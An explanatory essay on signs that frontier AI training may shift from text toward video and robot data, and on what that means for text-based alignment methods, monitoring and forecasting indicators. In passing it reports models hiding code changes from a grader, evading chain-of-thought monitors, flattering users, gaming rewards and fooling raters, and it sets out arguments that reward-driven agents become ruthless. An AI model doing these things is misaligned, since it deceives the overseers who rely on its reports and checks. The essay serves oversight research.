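# Leading indicators that frontier AI training is shifting away from text

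## What a shift away from text would mean, and why it matters for alignment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Researchers developed most current methods around language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learned largely from human writing and answer in writing. Other AI systems learn from video, sensor readings or recordings of robots at work. If the most capable systems came to learn mainly from such material, some alignment methods would still work and others would no longer apply. Which ones failed would depend on what had changed, and "a shift away from text" can mean at least four things.

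### The systems and their parts

A *language model* is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training) that predicts text one *token* at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a longer word. The model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, adds it to the end, and repeats this to write a sentence or a page. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a weekend in Lisbon, a language model writes the itinerary this way.

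*Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the model acquires its broad knowledge. Developers feed it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Post-training then adjusts the model for its intended use, for instance by rewarding some answers and penalising others.

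Pretraining is expensive, so developers building an agent (a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal) usually start from a large existing model, called the agent's *backbone*. A language backbone was trained to produce text. Vision-language models that answer questions about photographs also count as language backbones, since their output is text. A video backbone was trained to predict or generate video.

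*World model* is a looser term, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls it one of the most overloaded in AI, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). In the same article, Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, describes a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". In this sense, which is the one that matters for agents, a world model takes the present state of an environment and an action, and predicts the next state. For example, given a camera image of a mug near the edge of a table and a proposed push, the model produces an image, or a compact numerical summary of one, in which the mug lies on the floor. The model only predicts the result of the push. An agent is *planning in a learned model* when it runs several possible pushes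 through the model, compares the predicted results and picks one.

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a robot controller made by taking a model pretrained on images and text and training it further to output actions. For example, a VLA in a household robot takes in a camera image and the sentence "put the mug in the sink" and outputs arm movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the name to RT-2, which expressed arm movements as text tokens so that the model could produce motor commands the same way it produced words.

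A *world-action model*, or WAM, does the same job but is built on a video or world model. It predicts both what the camera will see next and what the arm should do. *LaLa-World* (2026) compares this with a person who, before moving a cup, can picture how it will move and where it will end up. According to the tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), the usual recipe is to take a video generator pretrained on large amounts of visual data, modify it to output actions as well, and train it further on robot recordings with action labels.

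In a slightly simplified version of Kadam and Parsa's notation, a VLA learns p(A | o, ℓ), the probability of a short run of actions A given sensor readings o and an instruction in words ℓ. A WAM learns p(O, A | o, ℓ), where O stands for future camera frames or compact summaries of them. Both include ℓ, so a robot with a video backbone can still take instructions in English.

A *text-light agent* is a goal-directed system that was trained mostly on non-text data and whose action-choosing part did not come from a language model. An example would be a robot that learned to unload a dishwasher from household video and its own practice, with a controller that never learned to write. A vision-language-action model (VLA) does not qualify, however much robot data it was trained on, because its controller was built from a language model. A text-light agent can still use some text. The survey *Toward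 Unified Robot Learning* (2026) separates world models that predict from a language instruction from those that predict from a sequence of robot actions, and a text-light agent could use either kind. AlphaGo, which defeated the best human Go players, was an early text-light agent that learned from board positions, but it could only play Go. The worry for alignment is about text-light agents with abilities as broad as those of the best language models.

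### Four changes that can come apart

The mildest change is in the *training-data mix*, the proportions of text, image, audio, video and action data a model trains on. A developer can add a lot of video and keep the same kind of backbone.

*Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is a separate quantity, because learning from an hour of video can take a lot of compute or a little. A video generator has to produce every frame, while a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) model predicts only a numerical summary of each frame. Kadam and Parsa describe LeWAM, a robot model that uses such summaries to reduce compute and has 0.4 billion trainable parameters, compared with 14 billion for DreamZero, a robot model built on a video generator. More video in the training data therefore need not mean a matching rise in compute. Conversely, a company could use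 a lot of compute to train a video generator for film-makers without changing its agents.

Replacing the backbone is a deeper change, which NVIDIA made in its GR00T robot models. GR00T N1 started from a vision-language model, whereas GR00T N2, which NVIDIA previewed in March 2026, is a world-action model based on DreamZero.

The last change is in whether an agent writes out a plan between seeing and acting. π0.5, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, writes a subtask in text before it moves. Its predecessor, π0, turns images and an instruction directly into movements. Both are built on language models, so an agent can stop planning in words even if it is still built on one.

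| Change | A case of it | What has stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| More non-text data in the mix | GR00T N1.7 adds 20,000 hours of video filmed from a person's viewpoint | The language backbone |
| More compute spent on non-text data | A company trains a bigger video generator for film-makers (invented case) | Its agents, with their data and their written plans |
| Agent not built from a language model | A robot with a video backbone has an extra module that writes out each plan (invented case) | Plans in words |
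| Plans not formed in words | π0 turns images and an instruction directly into movements | The language backbone |

Real systems often fall between these cases. UniWAM, a 2026 world-action model, adds a reasoning module alongside its video generator. π0.7 has a language backbone but uses a small world model to generate images of intermediate goals, so part of its plan is an image. An agent's ability to control a robot arm doesn't prove that the way agents plan has shifted. Kadam and Parsa note that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, controls robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running code.

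### Alignment methods that depend on text

Developers write specifications, which are documents describing how a model should behave. Anthropic's specification for Claude is called a constitution. In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes pretraining Claude models "to acquire language capabilities" and then giving them substantial post-training towards the values in the constitution. This method needs a model that can process the document and that already connects words such as "honest" and "harm" with thousands of cases, since no document can list them all. A controller that learned only from video has no such connections, so a sentence about honesty can't affect what it does.

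Human preference ratings enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards or penalises a system's outputs according to human judgements of which are better. With a chatbot, a rater typically reads two answers and marks the preferred one. RLHF depends less on text because people can also rate a video of a robot, though they may rate it badly. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini describe an agent that was meant to grasp a ball but learned to hover its arm between the camera and the ball, which fooled the human assessors. Written answers can mislead raters too, and they also cite language models that learned to tell users what they seemed to want to hear. But a rater can check a written claim against other sources, which is harder to do with a movement seen from one angle.

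Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model that answers at once says "sugar cube", while a model that writes out its steps considers a pencil and a candle, rejects both and gets it right. A person or a second AI system can read these steps and look for signs of trouble. In tests by Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 almost never got a harmful side task past an automated monitor that could read its reasoning, and did so somewhat more often when the reasoning was hidden. π0 produces no such text for a monitor to read.

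All three methods draw on what models learn about human values from text, though nobody designed text as a safety measure. Human writing is full of promises, complaints, laws, apologies and excuses, and a model that predicts it well has to capture a good deal of what people value. For example, a request to tidy the kitchen carries unstated conditions, such as not throwing away the post or shutting the cat in a cupboard. A language model can fill in many of these conditions because people have written about similar situations, but video seldom shows why breaking them would upset someone.

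The four changes threaten these methods to different degrees. Adding more video to the training mix, or spending more compute on it, does not by itself disable any of them as long as the agent keeps its language backbone and still reasons in words. If an agent stops planning in words, a monitor has no reasoning to read. If an agent has no language backbone, it loses the absorbed knowledge, and the written constitution no longer guides it, or at least not the part that chooses actions. Some safeguards don't depend on text. Sandboxing, which restricts a system's ability to affect the outside world, applies to robots as well as chatbots. Experiments are needed to show how much of each method would still work in practice.

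### The case for readable goals and plans

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have made the fullest argument that language in particular makes agents safer. They wrote it for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, when GPT-4 was the state of the art. What they call a *language agent* has a language model at its centre and stores its beliefs, goals, plans and observations in files as ordinary sentences. The agent uses the model to summarise what it observes, adds the summary to its beliefs, and then uses the model to make a plan that fits its beliefs and goals. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One resident, Sam Moore, starts the day with the goal of running in a local election and spends it asking the neighbours for their votes. People can find out Sam's goal by reading the file that stores it.

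They argue that this design eases three familiar problems. The first is *reward misspecification*, where the formula for success misses what the developer wanted. One team wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one but rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, so the agent learned to flip the red block over. A language agent would get the goal as a sentence, and its language model can tell flipping from stacking. The second is *goal misgeneralisation*, where the formula is sound but the system learns a similar goal instead, and the difference shows only in new surroundings. Agents trained to open chests with keys, in a setting with few keys, collected keys for their own sake once keys were plentiful. A language agent told what keys are for should stop when it has enough. The third is *uninterpretability*. Gato, a single network trained on text, images and games,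 has no stored beliefs or goals to inspect, and it can be hard to say why it does what it does.

They put numbers on the benefit. Joseph Carlsmith had estimated the chance of catastrophe from misaligned artificial general intelligence, given that someone builds it, as a product of four probabilities:

- 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones;
- 0.65 that some systems then meet inputs that set off power-seeking;
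- 0.4 that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity;
- 0.95 that this amounts to an existential catastrophe.

The product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut both values of 0.4 to 0.04 and the 0.65 to 0.325, which gives about 0.05%. A milder version, with 0.2, 0.49 and 0.2, gives about 1.9%. These figures illustrate what "very substantially" and "moderately" might mean and are not based on measurements. They also include a judgement that developers will deploy language agents widely. The reductions would not apply to a text-light agent, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge. They describe a much less safe future in which sophisticated descendants of Gato handle physical objects without stating their plans in natural language. They also concede that language agents may struggle with tasks that need know-how or experimentation, which would give developers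 a reason to invest in reinforcement learning.

The essay considers whether the language model at the centre might have its own goals and write plans that secretly serve them. It answers that the model does not know its outputs drive an agent, that its weights do not change while the agent runs, and that any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the readable memory. That answer is less convincing now, because companies sell language models as agents, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In some training exercises, Anthropic saw Claude hide changes to code from the automated system that graded its work. Written accounts were still of some use in such cases. When Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 records of these sessions and asked for a summary, without asking about the hidden changes, the model mentioned them 96.2%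 of the time.

Stated reasoning may also be unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes gave reasoning for an answer that the prompt had nudged them towards, without mentioning the nudge. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents would not get biased prompts, and that GPT-4 did not show the effect when they tried it. But an informal test of one model is weak evidence, and an agent that reads e-mail and web pages regularly encounters slanted text.

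A harder problem is that readable goals only move reward misspecification into the language model that interprets them. That model was itself trained with rewards, and such training can miss its target, as happened with the flattering models.

An overseer with a file of an agent's goals and plans is still better off than one without it, because the file provides something to check, even if it is not always truthful. World-action models offer a partial substitute. If the model generates video, an overseer can see what the agent expects to happen, such as a mug landing in the sink, but not why the agent is doing it. Models that predict compact summaries instead of pixels, as *LaLa-World* does, do not automatically provide even this video.

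### Where an agent's motives come from

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI that would learn as the brain does, explains the safety of language models differently. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he argues that a system able to found companies or invent new sciences cannot be choosing its actions at random. He thinks only two explanations of how it finds effective actions are plausible in practice. The first is that it has desires about how the future turns out and searches for actions that fulfil them. He calls this consequentialism, and reinforcement learning and planning algorithms both produce it. The second is that it imitates people by predicting what a skilled human would do and then doing it.

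Byrnes argues that this kind of search is ruthless unless someone deliberately prevents this. Given the goal "It's good if the human is happy", it would maximise the probability that the human is happy, which could mean forcibly drugging them. He thinks language models are milder because they imitate people, who are mostly not ruthless. Humans also learn by reinforcement, he says, but evolution gave them social instincts, and nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into an AI system.

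This distinction between searching and imitating only partly matches the one between text-light and language-built agents. The warning fully applies to an agent that plans in a learned world model to maximise a reward. A world-action model trained on recordings of people operating robots is an imitator, but it learns how people move their hands and very little about how they restrain or justify themselves. A language model can shift from imitating to searching without any reduction in its text training if developers give it enough reinforcement learning, and Byrnes expects any language model that reaches superintelligence this way to be just as ruthless.

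His evidence comes largely from experience with agents from the 2010s and earlier. In a standard example, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also use, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners was rewarded for hitting targets along the course. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Such agents had narrow goals and no knowledge of people. Their behavior shows that reward-driven search exploits gaps in the reward, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that understands what the reward was for.

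One commenter on the essay raised a different objection, that reinforcement learning on top of human imitation might yield agents that pursue goals of their own but whose goals are still human-like. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asked what would let them build new sciences, as humanity did. They would need some way to select which new ideas to keep, and he claims that only success in achieving goals can do this reliably, so the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries. He may be right about centuries, but the original text could matter much more over the months or years that a company uses a model. There is much less reason to hope for human-like goals in an agent trained on little human writing.

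A simpler doubt about both arguments is that a model can learn about human values from text without holding them. Byrnes gives an example in which "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". A system that avoids getting caught needs to understand very well what people count as a lie, and it can use that knowledge to fake honesty. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to give helpful answers, explained how to steal without getting caught. It probably knew what people think of theft, but that knowledge didn't stop it from answering.

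Even so, an agent cannot act on a value it cannot represent, and a text-light agent starts with less ability to represent values than a language model does. Adding a language module would not necessarily fix this. Suppose a robot's controller learned from video and reward, and a separate language model translates orders for it. The language model might correctly explain why the robot should not hurt anyone while the controller chose its movements by some other standard. An overseer who questioned the robot would get answers from the language model, which does not choose the robot's actions.

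## Choosing an indicator and testing it before relying on it

Each of the four changes would leave traces that outsiders might notice, such as a paper describing a new backbone, a jump in spending on robot data, or an agent that acts without first writing a plan. Some of these traces would also appear if nothing important had changed. An *indicator* is an observable quantity whose value changes the probability that the shift is under way. A good one passes five tests:

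1. It measures one of the four changes: in training data, training compute, the backbone or planning in words.
2. It moves early enough to leave time for research.
3. It rarely appears when no shift is happening.
4. People outside the company can observe it.
5. Publicity cannot easily produce it.

Sales of humanoid robots don't measure any of the four changes, because every robot sold could run on a VLA with a language backbone. The share of a company's compute that goes to video would measure one of them directly, but outsiders usually can't see it. Demonstration videos are easy to see and cheap to make, and a start-up that needs investors will make them whether or not others are adopting its method.

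It is hard to find an indicator that appears early in a shift and rarely appears without one. A laboratory's first exploratory paper on a new kind of agent comes early, but many such papers lead nowhere. If the most widely used general-purpose agent had a video backbone, there would be little doubt about the shift, but not much time left to prepare for it.

Many events pass some tests and fail others. For example, NVIDIA's preview of GR00T N2 was public and concerned the backbone. But NVIDIA sells chips to robot developers, so it had a commercial reason to make the announcement. GR00T is also a model for controlling robots, not one of the most capable general systems.

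### How far a reading should move a belief

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a reading supports the conclusion that the shift is happening. It is the probability of the reading if the shift is under way, divided by its probability if the shift is not under way.

Suppose someone puts the chance of the shift at 10%, and an indicator appears in 60% of cases where the shift is under way and 20% of cases where it is not. The ratio is 60/20, or 3. Out of 1,000 such cases, the shift is under way in 100, and the indicator appears in 60 of them. It also appears in 180 of the other 900. So the indicator appears 240 times, and 60 of those times the shift is real, which is 25%. The same calculation is quicker in odds:

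odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 25%.

A second indicator with a ratio of 3 raises the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%, if it is independent of the first. Two indicators are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the shift is happening, seeing one doesn't change the probability of seeing the other. If the second indicator only repeats the first, the probability stays at 25%. For example, ten news articles about one press release count as one indicator. A company that hires roboticists and buys robot recordings may be carrying out a single budget decision, so the two signs together deserve more weight than one sign but less than two independent ones.

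The absence of an indicator is also evidence. In the example, the indicator is absent in 40% of cases with a shift and 80% of cases without one, a ratio of one half, so its absence lowers the 10% probability of a shift to about 5%. Publicity weakens an indicator if companies learn to produce it at will. If it appeared in 50% of cases without a shift, the ratio for its presence would fall from 3 to 1.2, and seeing it would raise the probability from 10% to only about 12%.

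### What economists learned from currency crises

The figures of 60% and 20% are invented. Economists who study currency crises can estimate such figures because they have dozens of past crises to count. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) proposed a warning system, known as the signals approach, that monitors several economic quantities, each with its own threshold. When a quantity crosses its threshold, this signals that a crisis may follow within 24 months.

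*Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) describes a system that combines a currency's monthly fall with the country's monthly loss of foreign reserves, and counts a crisis when the combined figure exceeds its average by more than three standard deviations. The system tracks 15 monthly indicators, such as exports and share prices. An indicator gives a signal when it crosses a threshold based on that country's own history, for example when export growth is in the lowest tenth of the country's record. The system then sorts each month into one of four groups, according to whether there was a signal and whether a crisis followed.

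Berg and Pattillo, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tested how well the system would have predicted the Asian crisis of 1997. They set the thresholds using data up to April 1995 and applied them to later months. The table gives their results for a combined version of the system, which raised an alarm when the estimated chance of a crisis was above 25%.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
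|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 months (A) | 52 months (B) |
| No alarm | 91 months (C) | 286 months (D) |

The *noise-to-signal ratio* is the share of quiet months with a false alarm, divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a correct one:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

This is the inverse of an alarm's likelihood ratio, so a lower figure is better and an indicator at 1 is useless. Here it is about 0.61, which means a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. The alarms covered only a quarter of the pre-crisis months, and a crisis followed only 37% of the months with an alarm. That was still better than guessing, since a crisis followed 24% of the months without an alarm.

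A stricter threshold gave fewer false alarms but missed more crises. When Berg and Pattillo raised an alarm only if the predicted chance of a crisis was above 50%, five of the six alarms were correct, but the system missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months. The better threshold depends on how much harm false alarms do.

A single indicator can have a low noise-to-signal ratio and still have the same weakness. Edison (2000), working at the US Federal Reserve, tested 21 indicators in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* The real exchange rate, measured as its departure from trend, had the lowest ratio. But it ranked only fifteenth by the share of crises in which it gave any warning, because it signalled for months before some crises and never before others. An indicator that tracks backbones could likewise give no warning if companies kept their language models but stopped having agents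 plan in words, so someone watching for the shift needs indicators for more than one of the four changes.

Edison also combined indicators into a single index, giving more weight to those with less noise. She left out five of the 21. Some carried no information, and others were substitutes for indicators already in the index, so including them would have counted the same evidence twice.

Even with dozens of crises to learn from, some indicators that had looked good did poorly when retested. Kaminsky (1997) listed output and share prices among the five indicators with the best record. Berg and Pattillo, using a somewhat different set of countries and years, found noise-to-signal ratios of 1.14 for industrial production and 1.59 for share prices, so a crisis was slightly less likely after a signal from either. They warn that when there are many candidate indicators and few crises, a search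 will turn up some that fit the past by luck.

New data can also change which past events count as crises. Edison's data for Malaysia contained five crises before April 1995. When she added the years up to 1999, the turmoil of 1997 raised the threshold for an extreme event so much that only the 1997 crisis still qualified. If the AI shift were defined by unusual growth in video training, one very large project could have the same effect. A fixed definition, such as whether the part of an agent that chooses actions came from a language model, would not change as data were added.

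Berg and Pattillo also warn that a warning system may stop working once it is published, because governments and lenders react to it. AI companies could react too, for example by describing their training data more vaguely if they know outsiders are tracking how much of it is video. IMF staff have tracked several warning models since 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2004) reports mixed results, although one of the longer-range models did well compared with guesswork.

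### Choosing indicators without a record to count

There have been too few past shifts in AI training to calculate ratios. Two other methods help with choosing indicators when there is little history.

In *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), Dewar of RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for the US Army that starts with an organisation's existing plans. According to RAND's later book of the same title (2002), unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that leaders did not expect to fail or had forgotten they were making. The method has five steps. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, then pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan depends on them) and vulnerable (plausible events could break them). For these assumptions, they choose signposts to warn that an assumption is failing, shaping actions to help keep it true, and hedging actions to prepare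 for its failure.

A research group might plan to spend three years improving monitors that read an agent's chain of thought. The plan assumes that the most capable agents will keep writing out their reasoning. This assumption is load-bearing because the monitors are useless without it, and it is vulnerable because π0 already acts without written reasoning. A signpost would be a leading general-purpose agent that carries out long tasks without writing anything down. As a shaping action, the group could press developers to keep having agents write out their plans. As a hedge, one or two of its researchers could start testing ways to oversee agents that plan in video.

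The method connects each indicator to a decision and gives planners something useful to do before the signpost appears. But it provides no way to judge how much a signpost should change anyone's mind, and it doesn't protect against assumptions that nobody thought to list.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the value of an indicator for the Forecasting Research Institute by asking people how much it would change their forecasts. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a great deal. The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram that links possible events to the final outcome.

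The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. For example, they turned an expert concern about AI systems seeking power into a question about whether developers would have to try to disable such a system by 2050, at a cost of more than $5 million. The question writers also looked for ways a question could resolve "yes" or "no" for the wrong reason. A question about the shift away from text would need the same care. "Will leading agents use world models?" could resolve "yes" because a company had renamed its language model a world model. A better question is whether, by a given date, any of the three best agents on a named test will choose actions using a component that its developer did not build from a language model.

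Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how the answer would change their view of extinction. From these estimates the researchers calculated the *value of information*:

value of information = P(c) × D(U given c) + P(not c) × D(U given not c)

Here c is the event, U is the final outcome, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In this case it measures how far the forecast of U would move from its starting point. Dividing the result by its largest possible value gives the expected share of the forecaster's uncertainty about U that the answer would remove.

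The measure accounts for how often an indicator appears, which the likelihood ratio alone does not. In the earlier example, with a prior of 10%, an indicator that appears in 60% of cases with a shift and 20% without would remove about 10% of the uncertainty. Another indicator might appear in 3% of cases with a shift and 0.1% without. Its likelihood ratio is 30, so its appearance would be strong evidence of a shift, but it would remove only about 1.5% of the uncertainty on average because it almost never appears.

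McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. Their best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffectual response, was expected to remove 6.34% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. These figures come from quick estimates by eight people, and they measure how much the forecasters expected to change their minds. Nobody will know whether they do, or whether they are right to, until the questions are settled.

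The superforecasters also estimated the probability of combinations of events, such as two happening while two others did not. These estimates can show whether several indicators are really the same evidence, even when there is no history to check.

### Testing the method on the move to reasoning models

A recent shift in how developers improve language models offers a partial test of possible indicators. For several years, developers relied mainly on larger pretraining runs, with more text and more compute. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Its results improved with more of this training and with more computing time per answer. If we take that release as the date of the shift, we can look back at what outsiders could have seen.

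The earliest sign considered here came in May 2023, about 15 months before the release, when Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained a model to judge each step of a mathematical solution as well as whether the final answer was right. In November 2023, about ten months before the release, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024, two months before the release, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry.

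The paper was early, public and directly about training, but it was one of many papers on reasoning, most of which did not lead to a new generation of models, so its likelihood ratio was probably not much above 1. The report on Q* was more unusual, but outsiders could not check it, and it came out during the dispute over Sam Altman's removal as OpenAI's chief executive, when rumours about the company were common. The Strawberry report was more specific but left only two months to react. A careful observer might have raised their estimate after each report, but would have had little reason to redirect a research programme before the summer of 2024.

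Anyone who waited for reports that pretraining was running into trouble would have seen the new method on sale first. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), written early that year, describes reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large runs, and places the apparent decline in returns in "the past few months". It also notes that people disagreed about whether pretraining had hit a wall at all.

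The supply of text would have been a plausible but misleading indicator. Caputo cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens in the world, while leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion. On those figures, developers had room for several more rounds of growth, so an observer waiting for text to run out would have expected the shift to come years later than it did. Investment was another plausible indicator, but a weak one. Companies put huge sums into AI because they expected progress to continue, and they would have done so whether it came from pretraining or from reasoning.

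The size of training runs misled lawmakers as well as observers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶. Caputo argues that nearly every major regulation of frontier AI relied on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new abilities. In Dewar's terms, this assumption was load-bearing and vulnerable. EU officials can also classify a model by its capabilities, but Caputo expected the compute threshold to matter more in practice because it gave a definite cutoff.

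This test can't provide likelihood ratios. Estimating how often a sign such as the Lightman paper appears without a shift would require counting similar papers on methods that never took over, but the list above includes only signs that looked important once the outcome was known. An indicator that appears before only half of all shifts would still have a 50% chance of appearing before any single one. Edison's main sample, by comparison, had 91 currency crises.

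Unlike a move away from text, the move to reasoning kept the language backbone and led models to write out more of their thinking, which in some ways made them easier to monitor. OpenAI could develop it largely out of sight, with computers and text it already had. Building capable text-light agents may require new collections of video and robot recordings, which take time to gather and often involve outside suppliers, so outsiders could get more warning than they had in 2024. But the first capable text-light agent might come from a robotics company that people who follow language models rarely watch, and an observer who learned only from 2024 would be watching OpenAI instead.

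## Reading the training-data summaries that EU law requires

Few AI companies volunteer details of their training data, but EU law now requires them to publish a summary. The summaries follow a common format and give rough sizes for the text, images, audio and video used to train each model, so they are the obvious place to look for a change in the mix. In late 2026 they showed that several leading models had trained on video, but gave very little information about how much.

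### What the law requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build them into their own products. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary should help people exercise their legal rights. A photographer, for instance, might want to know whether a company had collected pictures from the site that hosts her work. Researchers are also intended readers, but the Commission did not design the template to track the balance between text and video.

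Most of the template covers the sources of the data, such as public datasets, licensed archives, web crawling, users and other AI models. In an opening table, providers report the size of each type of data by choosing one of three bands.

| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
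| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

A fifth row, "Other", lets a company name another type of data and choose its own unit. Recordings of robot movements or readings from touch sensors would go there.

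The counting rules limit what the bands can show. Sizes refer to the data after cleaning and filtering but before training, so they don't reveal how many times the model went through each item. The soundtrack of a video counts as video. Companies may leave out "dynamic datasets", which might include the experience that an agent keeps gathering through practice. They can give the sampling rate of their video in a comments box, but they don't have to. To protect trade secrets, the European Commission also doesn't require companies to disclose the exact mix of their data.

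The obligation took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A summary is due by the day the model goes on the EU market. If further training on new data makes the summary out of date, the company must publish an update every six months, or sooner after a major change.

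Many companies missed these deadlines. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the rules took effect, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only a brief description of the model's training data in the accompanying document. An exhaustive search reported in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found just five summaries by 12 January 2026. The summary for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI put on the EU market in December 2025, is marked version 1 and dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began.

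Even a summary published on time comes too late to serve as an early warning, because it appears when the model is released, months after the company collected the data and chose the design.

### Seven filings side by side

Across the three OpenAI models considered here, only video changed bands. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) places video in the middle band, while *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) place it in the top band. The other three types of data are in the top band in all three summaries.

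Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists both video and audio as "Not applicable". Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark merges images and video into one row called "Perception" and measures everything in tokens.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) covers one model. The table relies on Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* for Gemini's bands and for all of Grok's bands except text. Maynard keeps a dataset of these filings.

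| Model | Filing last updated | Text | Images | Audio | Video | Basis for the bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30 July 2026 | Top | Top | Top | Middle | Filing |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 July 2026 | Top | Top | Top | Top | Filing |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September 2026 | Top | Top | Top | Top | Filing |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 | Top | Top | Not applicable | Not applicable | Filing |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 July 2026 | Top | Top | Top | Top | Maynard |
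| Muse Spark | 8 July 2026 | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens, with video | Over 10 trillion tokens | Counted with images | Filing |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Top | Top | Top | Top | Filing for text, Maynard for the rest |

The entries that rest on Maynard are less certain, because he places Muse Spark in the top band for images and video although Meta gave no number of images or hours. He may have assigned bands to other irregular answers too.

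OpenAI's training video rose from the middle band for GPT-5.2 to the top band, over a million hours, for GPT-5.5. OpenAI was still collecting data for GPT-5.2 in August 2025 and for GPT-5.5 in February 2026. The bands don't show the size of the increase, which could have been from 900,000 hours to 1.1 million or from 20,000 to 50 million. They also can't show any further increase, because the top band has no upper limit. A later OpenAI model could train on a hundred times as much video as Astra, and OpenAI would tick the same box.

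Text has the same problem. Maynard points out that Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, is in the same text band as Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5.

Meta's answer is the only one that gives visual data and text in the same unit. If it is accurate, Muse Spark's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of images and video, which would be the strongest sign in the table of a corpus with a large non-text part. But Meta gave the same size and description for text, perception and audio, so it may have copied the top text band into every row without calculating anything. The audio figure adds to that suspicion, because at 25 tokens per second, 10 trillion tokens would be about 111 million hours of sound. A much finer encoding, at 500 tokens per second, would reduce that to 5.6 million hours, but Meta does not state which encoding it used.

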